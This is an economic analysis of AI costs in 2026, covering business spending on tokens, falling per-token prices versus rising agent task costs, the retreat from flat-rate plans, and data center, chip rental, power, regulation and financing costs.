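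In 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills predicted in Forbes, under the headline *Dig More Coal—the PCs Are Coming*, that the digital economy could use half of America's electricity within a decade. They believed the internet already used about 8%. Koomey and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that figure about eight times too high, partly because Mills had greatly overestimated the power that computers and network equipment drew. A later study by the laboratory put all office and network equipment at about 2% of US electricity use. Data centers still used only about 2% in 2010. Investors at the time of the forecast believed internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, which made such predictions easier to accept.

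Some companies underestimated what they would spend on AI in 2026. Uber spent its annual budget for Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code in four months, according to Axios' *Revenge of the AI bubble* (2026). It then capped employees' use, so extrapolating from those four months would have overestimated its spending for the rest of the year.

### What businesses paid for AI in 2026

Some of the best public data on AI bills comes from Ramp, which manages corporate cards and bill payments for more than 70,000 American businesses. Before spending slowed, Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* reported that the top 1% of firms by AI spending per employee spent about $7,450 per employee a month, up 14.1% from the previous month, while the median firm spent $11.38.

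Ramp also publishes an effective price, the amount its customers paid per million tokens. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* put it at $1.15 in March 2026 and 68 cents in early September, a fall of 41%. The effective price falls when sellers cut their prices or when customers choose cheaper models. In April, Ramp found that businesses paid 7 cents per million tokens for GPT-5-nano and $1.42 for GPT-5.5, so switching models can save far more than most price cuts.

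Both causes contributed. OpenAI's effective price fell 38% and Anthropic's 22% between August 1 and early September (Roytburg 2026, *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*). Meanwhile, companies told Ramp they were making cheaper models the default for employees, and the share of tokens from frontier models fell from 53% to 45%. Ramp's spending data suggest that frontier tokens cost about 2.6 times as much as others. If so, this shift alone lowered the average price by about 7%. The frontier share was still higher than at the start of July, so price cuts and switching between models of the same class probably mattered more over the whole summer.

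Token spending by businesses on Ramp was flat in August and September even though use rose, according to *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026). Total AI spending then rose 1.65% to a new peak in October, according to *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026). The average token price had fallen 21% in a month, so token use must have risen by more than a quarter just to keep spending level.

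Some of Ramp's other figures are less reliable. Among the top 1% of firms, monthly spending per employee fell from $7,976 in July to $7,205 in August, but was $10,200 in October. A rise of over 40% in two months is hard to reconcile with nearly flat total spending, especially since Kharazian says these firms provide 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from Ramp's businesses. Ramp warns that the group is small, and it had already revised the July figure up by 8%. Its price data also vary between publications. Phillips gives the peak as $1.22 in late February, while Ramp's page on model costs lists an average of 72 cents for April, probably because it uses a different method.

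Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* covers a broader market and shows a steeper fall. It fell to 65 cents per million tokens on November 21 from the late-May peak of $2.07 that Phillips reports. Despite its name, the index measures the average price paid per token, weighted by use, rather than total spending.

The index's name has caused confusion. The average price it tracks had doubled since late 2025, but in June, Fortune (2026) cited the index as evidence that spending on language models had doubled. It quoted Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, who called this the Jevons paradox in action. Silicon Data explains that the index rises when customers move to more expensive models, even if no seller changes its prices. Slok may still have been right that total spending was rising, but the index doesn't measure total spending.

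### Figures that don't multiply out

Spending equals use times the average price, so the changes in any two should determine the change in the third, but the published figures aren't always consistent. Several of them cover OpenRouter, a platform through which developers can use models from many companies.

| Data | Use | Spending | Published price change | Price change implied by use and spending |
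|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp, January 2025 to November 2026 (Tunguz) | 84.8× | 28.8× | −54% | −66% |
| Ramp, shorter period (Tunguz) | 11.1× | 4.7× | −43% | −58% |
| OpenRouter, January to November 2026 (EconoTimes) | 44× | 7.6× | −83% | −83% |
| Paid model use, October to November 2026 (EconoTimes) | 1.79× | 1.08× | −39% | −40% |
| OpenRouter, August 2026 (Xinhua) | 1.47× | 1.07× | | −27% |

The third row is from EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026), the fourth from EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026), and the last from Xinhua's *供给端竞争加剧等因素驱动词元市场“量升价跌”* (2026), which cites a JPMorgan report. The figures in these three rows are consistent apart from rounding, but Tunguz's are not, perhaps because Ramp's price, use and spending series cover different purchases.

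Tunguz reports that a 1% price drop leads to 4.3% more token use on Ramp. He evidently divided the logarithm of 11.1 by the logarithm of the price change. With the price change that his use and spending figures imply, the result would be 2.8. Neither number is an elasticity, because the simple ratio also includes growth in demand from other causes:

ln(*Q*₂/*Q*₁) / ln(*p*₁/*p*₂) = *ε* + ln(*A*₂/*A*₁) / ln(*p*₁/*p*₂)

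The last term is large when demand grows quickly and prices fall slowly. Suppose the true elasticity is 0.8 and better products raise demand by 50% each quarter. The ratio is 5.7 in a quarter when the price falls 8% and 1.2 in a quarter when it falls 60%, even though customers are equally sensitive to price in both.

EconoTimes reports that OpenRouter's own elasticity measure fell from 5.5 in the second quarter to 1.6 in the third and 1.2 in the fourth. If OpenRouter calculates a similar ratio, the measure would have fallen once prices started dropping faster, even if the market was not becoming saturated.

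Causes other than lower prices were clearly important to growth in 2026. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that the platform handled 5.4 trillion tokens in the first week of December 2025 and 250 trillion in the last full week of November 2026. The share sent by AI agents, which work through a task in many steps, rose from 19% to 79%. Token use by agents therefore grew about 190-fold, and all other use grew about 12-fold. Lower prices made agents more affordable, but developers adopted them largely because they had become good enough to use.

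### Why a task can cost more with cheaper tokens

Because an agent rereads the whole conversation at each step, its token use grows much faster than the number of steps. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the agent rereads 90,000 tokens over a 10-step task and 9.9 million, or 110 times as many, over a 100-step task. The cache discount on reread text, which Tunguz puts at up to 90%, offsets part of the added cost. The table, which ignores the higher price of output, shows a hypothetical agent that takes on longer work after prices fall by 80%.

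| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 10 | 100 |
| New tokens | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| Reread tokens | 90,000 | 9.9 million |
| Price per million new tokens | $1.00 | $0.20 |
| Price per million reread tokens | $0.10 | $0.02 |
| Cost of one attempt | 2.9 cents | 23.8 cents |
| Average price per million tokens | 26 cents | 2.4 cents |

The attempt costs eight times as much, even though the average price per token has fallen by 91%. The average fell by more than the 80% cut in list prices because a larger share of the tokens now gets the discount. OpenRouter's co-founder Chris Clark told Phillips that this shift is happening in practice and is helping to lower the published averages. An index of average prices can therefore fall fastest while agents are making each task more expensive.

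Retries and longer reasoning add to the cost. If an agent succeeds half the time and the user keeps trying until it does, the year 2 task takes two attempts on average and costs about 48 cents.

In return, the user may get a much better result. A 10-step agent might fix one function in a program, while a 100-step agent might fix the whole program, a job that would have cost far more in year 1. A larger bill per task, like the rising cost of running the best available models, is compatible with a steep fall in the quality-adjusted price.

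### The retreat from flat rates

Agents also made flat-rate AI plans hard to sustain. Suppose a seller has 100 subscribers who each pay $20 a month. Ninety cost $5 each to serve and ten cost $100 each, so the seller takes in $2,000 and spends $1,450. If the ten heavy users start running agents and use five times as many tokens, the seller's costs rise to $5,450. Even if the cost per token then halves, the seller loses $725 a month.

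In April 2026 Anthropic stopped covering the popular agent tool OpenClaw under its flat-rate subscriptions and began charging for that use per token. Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code, explained that "our subscriptions weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools" (Tangermann, 2026, *The Horrible Economics of AI Are Starting to Come Crashing Down*). GitHub later moved Copilot, its coding assistant, to usage-based billing, and Axios reports that the cost of heavy use shocked some customers. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's plan for large companies had already moved toward usage-based billing.

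Home internet providers have mostly kept flat rates because people can watch only a limited amount of video in a day. But an AI agent can keep using tokens while its owner sleeps, and one person can run many agents at once. Flat rates for AI are therefore likely to last mainly where the seller can cap use or where a person has to read every answer.

Usage charges discourage low-value use, as water meters do, and some AI use in early 2026 had little value. Axios reported that Amazon shut down an internal ranking of employees by token use after some of them ran throwaway tasks to raise their rank. Part of the later slowdown in spending may be a one-time effect of companies cutting this kind of waste.

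The new limits are also evidence against the claim that AI is already too cheap to meter, since a company that caps its employees' use or steers them away from the best models to save money is rationing AI.

### Two readings of the evidence

Optimists about AI revenue think lower prices will keep raising total spending. Their evidence is strongest over longer periods. Spending on OpenRouter rose 7.6-fold between January and mid-November 2026 despite the 83% fall in the average price. Anthropic's revenue grew 13.6-fold to $16.3 billion in the first half of the year, according to Tunguz. He also says Anthropic's quarterly sales growth rose from 48% to 132% after Opus 4.5 cut the cost of a task in November 2025, and infers an elasticity well above 1. But Opus 4.5 was also a better model, so the faster growth could equally be a response to quality. a16z's *Jevons or Bust* is more cautious, even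 though the venture capital firm has reason to hope that demand is elastic. It says of whether lower prices increase paid use, "seems like it, but it's a little hard to tell."

Skeptics point to the months since August. Dubach (2026) argues in *Jevons Paradox in AI* that use is rising about as fast as prices are falling, so cheaper inference doesn't increase revenue by itself. Dubach notes that Google processes 330 times as many tokens as two years ago, but prices have fallen almost as fast. The recent data from Ramp and OpenRouter fit this view. Paid use on OpenRouter rose 39% in the four weeks to mid-November compared with the previous four weeks, while spending didn't grow.

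Neither dataset covers the whole market. Ramp's data omits many large contracts and purchases through cloud marketplaces, which account for nearly half of Anthropic's revenue, according to Tunguz. OpenRouter's data excludes subscriptions and direct purchases from AI companies. Xinhua reports that some large companies have moved AI work onto their own computers, where their tokens no longer count as spending on a seller's service. The results can also depend heavily on what each source counts. The EconoTimes report on paid model use shows spending growing 40% in October, when Ramp's total grew by less than 2%.

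The skeptics probably explain the autumn better, because by several measures use rose about as fast as prices fell. This suggests an elasticity of about 1 at most, and less if better models were also increasing demand. But a few months of data aren't enough to establish that demand is saturated, particularly when companies were correcting the excesses of the spring. Over the whole year, new uses seem to have affected bills more than price cuts did.

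Investors and customers also want different outcomes. Tangermann cites an estimate by the research firm Gartner that, at a 10% profit margin per token, token use would have to grow 50,000- to 100,000-fold by 2030 to pay for the planned data centers. That is about 15- to 18-fold a year for four years. OpenRouter grew faster than that in 2026, but from a small base and partly by attracting customers from elsewhere. Customers benefit if use rises while spending stays flat, because they get more AI for the same money.

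Customers' responses to individual price cuts would be better evidence than these totals. When OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% in July, customers had to use more than five times as many Luna tokens for spending on the model to rise. Even a rise in spending wouldn't prove that demand for AI is elastic, because some customers would have switched from other models. A researcher would need to compare total AI spending by customers who had a use for Luna with that of similar customers who didn't, over a period when no important new model came out.

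Data on computing power would test the Jevons paradox directly. EconoTimes points out that token counts are a poor measure of computing power, since a small model needs much less hardware per token than a large one. If token use rose only because customers moved to small models, total computing for inference could stay flat. Rising rental prices for AI chips suggest that total computing has grown.

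Spending outside technology companies would show whether AI is finding new uses. Engineering teams account for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp can assign to a department, a share that has fallen since the summer. Customer support's share grew from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October. The median firm still spends only $16.32 per employee a month, so spending has plenty of room to grow. But Kharazian expects support teams to choose cheaper models, which would limit what they add to AI companies' revenue.

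The weekly pattern of use may give the earliest warning of another surge in demand. If agents worked around the clock without supervision, about 14% of business token use would fall on a Sunday. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the actual share on Ramp fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, close to the 6.5% for ordinary card purchases. The low share suggests that employees' working hours still limit how much AI businesses use. This is consistent with OpenRouter's finding that agents use most tokens, because an employee can start an agent on Monday morning and check its work an hour later. If agents no longer needed supervision, use could grow much faster than prices fall, and bills would rise again.

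## What sets the cost of AI: chips, power, construction and rules

How far AI bills can fall depends partly on the cost of supplying AI. Among the historical cases, chips got cheaper for decades while American nuclear reactors got more expensive. An AI data center has something in common with both, because it houses mass-produced chips in buildings constructed on site, often under permits that neighbors can contest.

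### The cost breakdown

In Epoch AI's model, a typical one-gigawatt data center owned by a large US cloud company costs about $8.5 billion a year, with the price of the servers and buildings spread over their useful lives. A gigawatt is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. Servers account for 60% of the yearly cost, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

Electricity accounts for much less, at $590 million a year, or 7% of the total. The model assumes that electricity costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, that the equipment runs at 71% of its maximum power on average, and that cooling and other overheads add 14%, which brings the site's use to about 7.1 billion kilowatt-hours a year. The remaining third of the total pays for networking equipment, the building, its substation, maintenance, taxes, staff, land and water.

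The same shares apply to each token. If a million tokens cost $1 to serve, about 60 cents goes to servers and 7 cents to electricity. The $1 doesn't include training and research, which a company that sells tokens also has to pay for.

In this respect AI looks more like chips than like power stations. Doubling the price of everything in the remaining third of the cost, which includes some mass-produced networking equipment, would raise the total by only a third. By contrast, tripling a reactor's construction cost raises the cost of its electricity by about 140%.

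The cost of the servers is harder to break down. Epoch AI estimates that memory made up 63% of the cost of AI chip components at the end of 2025, up from 52% at the start of 2024. Advanced packaging, which joins a processor and its memory into one unit, made up 15%, and the processor's silicon made up 13%. But components are only part of what a buyer pays. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* reports estimates by the research firm Bernstein that chip foundries and memory makers each receive only 3 to 4% of the money spent on building a data center. Much of a server's price probably covers chip design and the designers' profits, so stronger competition for Nvidia could make AI cheaper without any technical advance.

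TrendForce estimates that memory and storage take up 47% of cloud companies' capital spending, while Bernstein puts memory's share at 4%. Bernstein's figures are based on an older generation of servers and may predate the jump in memory prices, but even a fourfold price rise would raise that share to only about 14%. The two firms may be counting different spending, and memory's share remains the most uncertain part of the breakdown.

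### Could AI cost little more than its electricity?

Altman expects the cost of AI to converge toward the cost of electricity. By Epoch AI's figures, a data center's costs would have to fall about 14-fold for that to happen. Servers, buildings, networking and staff would have to become nearly free, and investors would have to accept almost no return.

His estimate of 0.34 watt-hours per ChatGPT query gives a rough idea of electricity's share of token prices. If the average query produced 500 tokens, a million tokens would need 0.68 kilowatt-hours, which would cost about 6 cents at Epoch AI's electricity price. Fable 5.2 costs $40 per million output tokens, about 700 times as much. That comparison exaggerates the gap, since a frontier model in late 2026 probably uses more energy per token than ChatGPT did in 2025. But even if it used ten times as much, electricity would be less than 2% of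 the price.

Rental contracts support a similar conclusion. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares what customers pay to use a megawatt of AI computing for a year. The table adds the cost of electricity from Epoch AI's model.

| | Million dollars per megawatt per year | Electricity's share |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity alone | 0.6 | 100% |
| Epoch AI's estimate of the full cost | 8.5 | 7% |
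| Five-year contracts | 9.7–18.7 | 3–6% |
| Contracts of three to six months | about 40 | 1.5% |

The full cost may now be higher than Epoch AI's estimate. In October, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said a gigawatt of AI infrastructure costs about $50 billion to build. Spread over five years, that is $10 billion a year before interest, which would make electricity's share even smaller.

Electricity's share of the cost of AI is easy to overestimate. In *AI Electricity use*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, John Q (2026) assumed that electricity made up 25% of OpenAI's cost of serving customers. One reader thought it should be well over 50%, and John Q replied that chips are the other big expense because they don't last long. Epoch AI's model suggests that he was right about chips but that even 25% is too high for electricity.

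Altman's forecast is therefore a long way from coming true, but it is less dramatic than it sounds, because a 14-fold fall would take about 14 months at his rate of tenfold a year. Most of the long-run decline he expects would have to come from using less energy per token, which would also reduce the electricity cost of each token. Electricity sets a less firm floor on the cost of AI than coal did on the cost of coal power, because nobody knows how little energy an answer of a given quality requires.

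### Why rents rose while token prices fell

AI companies rent many of their chips, and in 2026 the rents rose steeply. Ornn publishes an index of completed rental deals for several Nvidia chips. Of the three below, the H200 is the oldest and the B300 the newest. The spring prices come from Tunguz, and the autumn prices from a Chinese news story reposted by SpaceX资讯 (2026), in *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*.

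| Price per chip-hour | Early March | Late April | Autumn peak | Late November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | $2.03 | $3.15 | $7.77 | $6.53 |
| B200 | $2.31 | $4.95 | $9.95 | $9.07 |
| B300 | | | $14.30 | $10.87 |

Price levels differ between indexes. Silicon Data put the B200 at $6.94 on about November 21, almost a quarter below Ornn's figure. Posted prices rose more slowly. In Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, which collects them from 75 providers, the median for the newest group of chips rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, while the median for the oldest group fell from $1.77 to $1.06.

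By contrast, Silicon Data's index of token prices fell by 69% between late May and November 21, including an 18% drop in the final week. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, concludes that the industry's costs exceed what it can charge, and that the gap is growing.

That doesn't follow from the two indexes alone. The cost of the chips needed for a token is

rent per chip-hour ÷ tokens per chip-hour

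B200 rents rose by 83% between late April and late November, while token prices fell by 69%. To keep the same margin, a seller renting at those prices would have needed each chip to produce nearly six times as many tokens per hour. Better software alone is unlikely to have achieved that in seven months. But customers moved to smaller models and agents reread more cached text, and both need much less computing per token. Together these changes could explain a large part of the sixfold increase.

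Most large sellers also don't pay those rents. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes an index that the firm builds by surveying chip buyers and sellers, covering terms from on-demand rental to five years. For most of 2026, large AI companies took almost all new capacity on contracts of up to five years, according to SemiAnalysis data in 华尔街见闻's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026). Rentals of under three years nearly stopped, and the few remaining deals distorted prices. An index of short-term rents therefore shows what latecomers paid, which can be several times what OpenAI or Google pays for the same computing.

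Four explanations for the divergence are common, and they make different predictions.

| Explanation | What it accounts for | What should happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce capacity | Rising rents | Rents fall as new data centers open |
| Efficiency gains | Falling token prices | Token prices keep falling even if rents stay high |
| Price war between OpenAI and Anthropic | Falling token prices | Prices level off or rise once the companies need profits |
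| Competition from open-weight models | Falling token prices | Prices fall most where an open-weight rival is nearly as good, and stay low |

Scarcity explains chip rents well. Tunguz adds that every major model release since September 2025 came just before or during a jump in B200 rents, although releases have been so frequent that many would have done so by chance. For token prices, the other three explanations all have some support, and they probably reinforced one another. The best way to separate them is to look at the prices of models with no close open-weight rival. OpenAI's September release of a model comparable to GPT-6 Astra at a fifth of the price suggests that efficiency or the price war matters even for those models.

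Outsiders may soon find it easier to separate costs from margins. *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品* (吳, 2026) reports that in December the financial data company S&P Global began publishing daily prices for four Nvidia chips, both per chip-hour and per million output tokens. If the per-token figure reflects the chips needed to produce the tokens, comparing it with token prices would roughly show sellers' margins.

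### The first falls in rents

Rents for AI chips started to fall in November, when contract prices for the B300 and the related GB300 dropped 10%, according to SemiAnalysis. It was the first monthly fall on record for most contracts. SpaceX, which owns large data centers, cut its price for small clusters of Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, according to 钛媒体's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%，并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*. That is about what it charges Anthropic and Google for bulk orders, so small customers no longer pay extra because chips are scarce. Anthropic has also decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s. SpaceX is offering them for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% below the market price.

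The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* calls this a sudden overhang of supply. SemiAnalysis attributes the fall to new capacity and sees no sign of weaker demand. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, says rents are still rising fast for large clusters with high-speed connections and falling mainly for clusters of fewer than 5,000 chips. Musk has an interest in saying so because he rents out large clusters, but he is also trying to rent GB300s for SpaceX's own Grok model, which would be odd if he expected a general glut.

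It is too early to tell who is right. EconoTimes even reported in late November that rents had risen that month. By Ornn's figures, B200 rents in late November were still almost four times their early March level, so a further large fall would mostly reverse this year's increase.

### Which bottlenecks will ease first

Short-term customers pay about $40 million a year for a megawatt that costs about $10 million a year to provide. Construction affects AI prices mainly because slow building lets this gap persist. The research firm 451 Research, cited by 吳, estimates that the AI servers it expects manufacturers to ship will need more than 60 gigawatts of additional data center capacity by the end of 2030. At Huang's price, 60 gigawatts would cost $3 trillion.

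Chips may become easier to get in early 2027. SemiAnalysis says buyers can already reserve 20,000 GB300s for delivery from February. An Nvidia program is adding more than 600 megawatts of capacity, mostly for leases of one to three years. SpaceX is building up to 3 gigawatts and plans to rent out part of it on short terms without waiting for customers to sign up.

Advanced packaging looks like less of a problem than memory. Epoch AI estimates that spending on AI chip components rose from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and that memory accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. Packaging's share of the cost fell even though its suppliers had to serve a much larger market. Memory will probably stay expensive, since TrendForce expects DRAM prices to keep rising, though more slowly, until at least the second half of 2027.

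Power will probably take the longest. The Information reports that data center builders have to wait for gas turbines, and that GE Vernova, a large manufacturer, has raised its prices and profit margins. It also reports delays in connecting to the grid, getting local approval, installing water cooling and getting the chips to run. Spending more money can't remove some of these constraints, because grid connections, permits and construction can take years, according to a post on CFA UK's *Technology and Innovation Community*, a forum for investment professionals.

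Turbine makers can charge more because delay costs their customers so much. Bernstein puts generators and turbines at about 6% of the cost of a data center, or $3 million per megawatt at Huang's price. A month of short-term rent is worth $3.3 million per megawatt, so a builder could pay double for its turbines and still gain if that let it open a month earlier. On a five-year contract, a month is worth only $0.8 million to $1.6 million per megawatt, so if rents keep falling, builders will have less reason to outbid one another for turbines.

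None of this has stopped the largest projects from growing. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Better chips account for part of that growth, but the nuclear industry, which took more than seven years to build each plant, never grew nearly as fast.

### Rules on data centers

People oppose data centers for several reasons besides a dislike of AI. *Air pollution from data center power projects is a rising concern* (Rives, 2026) describes critics in a rural Ohio county who fear pollution from a gas-fired power project for data centers. In Pennsylvania, advocacy groups are challenging the air quality permit the state issued in November 2025 for a 4.4-gigawatt project. Others worry about water, or that households will pay for power lines that mainly serve data centers. John Q considers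 the problem of who pays for power lines real but fixable. Compute Forecast's *Virginia Rep. Subramanyam Unveils National Data Center Legislation Package* describes bills proposed by Suhas Subramanyam, a congressman from Virginia, on where companies can build, who pays for the power and how much water they use. Phillips reports that resistance to AI construction was an issue in the November 2026 elections, and expects it to make AI more expensive to provide.

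Some rules would raise the cost of AI more than others. Making data centers pay the full cost of the power plants and lines they need would add little to the price of AI. If it raised their electricity price by 50%, their total costs would rise by about 3.5%. Households near a large data center might save noticeably, so this looks like a cheap way to meet one of the main objections to data centers.

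A state limit on data center construction restricts supply. Existing data centers would cost the same to run, but their owners could charge more for longer. One state's limit would mostly move construction elsewhere. Limits in many states at once could keep rents high across the country, and would both raise the price of existing AI and delay new models.

The Pennsylvania case most resembles what happened to reactors, since a court or regulator could change the terms after a company has committed its money. Data center builders are less exposed to such changes than nuclear utilities were. They finish sooner, so the rules have less time to change, and they can install their servers in another building if a project fails. Their main risk is buying the servers too early. If servers with a five-year life wait six months for power, each useful month costs 11% more. A builder who expects a dispute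 can avoid much of this extra cost by ordering servers later.

### Export controls and rules on models

The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, mainly to keep them from strengthening China's military and its AI industry. The latest controls also cover Chinese companies' remote use of Nvidia chips in other countries. The controls raise costs for Chinese developers, but their first effect elsewhere has been to lower costs. SemiAnalysis says that data centers now need new tenants for about 300 megawatts of capacity formerly rented to overseas customers, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expects this to help American AI companies in the short term.

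In the longer term, the controls could instead raise prices for American customers if they weaken the Chinese open-weight developers that compete with OpenAI and Anthropic. Supporters of the controls would presumably accept higher prices, since they never intended the controls to make AI cheaper.

Rules on the models themselves have less effect on the cost of existing AI. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, and requires those with the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. Supporters argue that customers and the public can't judge these risks themselves. Most of the cost of complying is fixed for each model, so a large developer can spread it over trillions of tokens, which would be harder for a small one. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules, and it can require a developer to restrict or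 withdraw a model. This could affect a model that customers already rely on, much as new safety rules affected half-built reactors. But unlike a utility with a reactor, the developer could still sell the model outside the EU.

The frontier bills before Congress and the proposals to pace AI development mainly target models that nobody can buy yet. Their supporters want time to test and prepare for more capable systems before companies deploy them. Such rules would delay more capable models but probably not change the price of existing ones at first. They might lower that price, because training and inference compete for the same chips. Musk, for example, is looking for chips to rent for Grok so that he can use SpaceX's Colossus 2 data center entirely for training. A company that had to postpone a training run could use the chips to serve customers instead.

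A long delay in training large models would, however, eventually mean fewer good small ones, because many cheap small models are trained on the output of larger ones. The effect would depend on where a law set its threshold. Developers could keep making existing capability cheaper if the law covered only the largest training runs, but the threefold yearly gain from better algorithms would probably slow if it covered most new models.

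### Short-lived chips and borrowed money

The cost of AI depends heavily on how long chips stay useful. In Epoch AI's model, the one-gigawatt data center costs about $13 billion a year if its computing equipment lasts three years, and $7 billion if it lasts seven. Recent rental prices suggest that chips can stay useful for fairly long. Nvidia's A100, introduced in 2020, still rented for $1.64 an hour in November 2026, according to Silicon Data. But that was during a shortage, and owners would retire old chips sooner if new ones were easy to get.

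Interest rates also affect the cost of AI. Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, which would make them more dependent on outside money. Smaller companies already borrow heavily. *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, pays 7% on almost all of its debt because its customers have good credit. Investors now want 15 to 16% on its ordinary bonds. The table shows the yearly payment on $1 billion of servers if the owner repays the loan over the servers' useful life.

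| Useful life | At 7% interest | At 15% interest |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $381 million | $438 million |
| 5 years | $244 million | $298 million |
| 7 years | $186 million | $240 million |

A higher interest rate adds 22% to the cost of servers that last five years. Shortening their life to three years adds 56%, even at the lower rate.

If demand is lower than expected, prices will probably fall first and recover later. Owners who have already bought chips are better off running them as long as the rent covers electricity and other running costs. Electricity costs only about $0.6 million per megawatt a year, so rents could fall far below the $8.5 million full cost before owners switched chips off. Unlike the fiber glut, a chip glut would end within a few years as the chips aged. Prices would then have to cover the full cost again, which might include a higher interest rate because lenders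 had lost money.

The length of a chip rental contract determines who takes the loss if rents collapse. Customers on CoreWeave's short contracts pay $40 million per megawatt, partly because they can leave within months. AI companies with five-year contracts pay much less, but if rents collapsed they would be stuck with the old price, and a new competitor could rent chips for less and undercut them. Anthropic's decision to give up its H200s shows how useful it is to be able to leave.

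John Q estimates that supporting the valuations of the leading AI companies would take about 50 times OpenAI's current spending on serving customers. He considers this impossible because it would use half as much electricity as the United States now consumes. His estimate assumes that electricity makes up 25% of costs. If the share is 7%, the same spending would use about 14% of current US consumption, which is a great deal of power but not obviously impossible. His argument then depends more on whether customers will pay enough to justify the valuations.

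The table sorts AI's main cost components by how companies produce them. Shares of yearly cost come from Epoch AI, and shares of construction spending come from Bernstein.

| Component | Size | How companies produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | Part of servers, which are 60% of yearly cost | Standardized and mass-produced |
| Memory | Part of servers; estimates of its share conflict | Standardized and mass-produced |
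| Networking equipment | Part of the remaining third of yearly cost | Standardized and mass-produced |
| Turbines, transformers and backup power | About 15% of construction spending | Factory-made parts, but built on site and subject to permits |
| Cooling | About 4% of construction spending | Factory-made parts, but built on site and subject to permits |
| Building and grid connection | Part of the remaining third of yearly cost | Built on site and subject to permits |
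| Electricity | 7% of yearly cost | From power plants built on site and subject to permits |
| Data center staff | Part of the remaining third of yearly cost | Neither |
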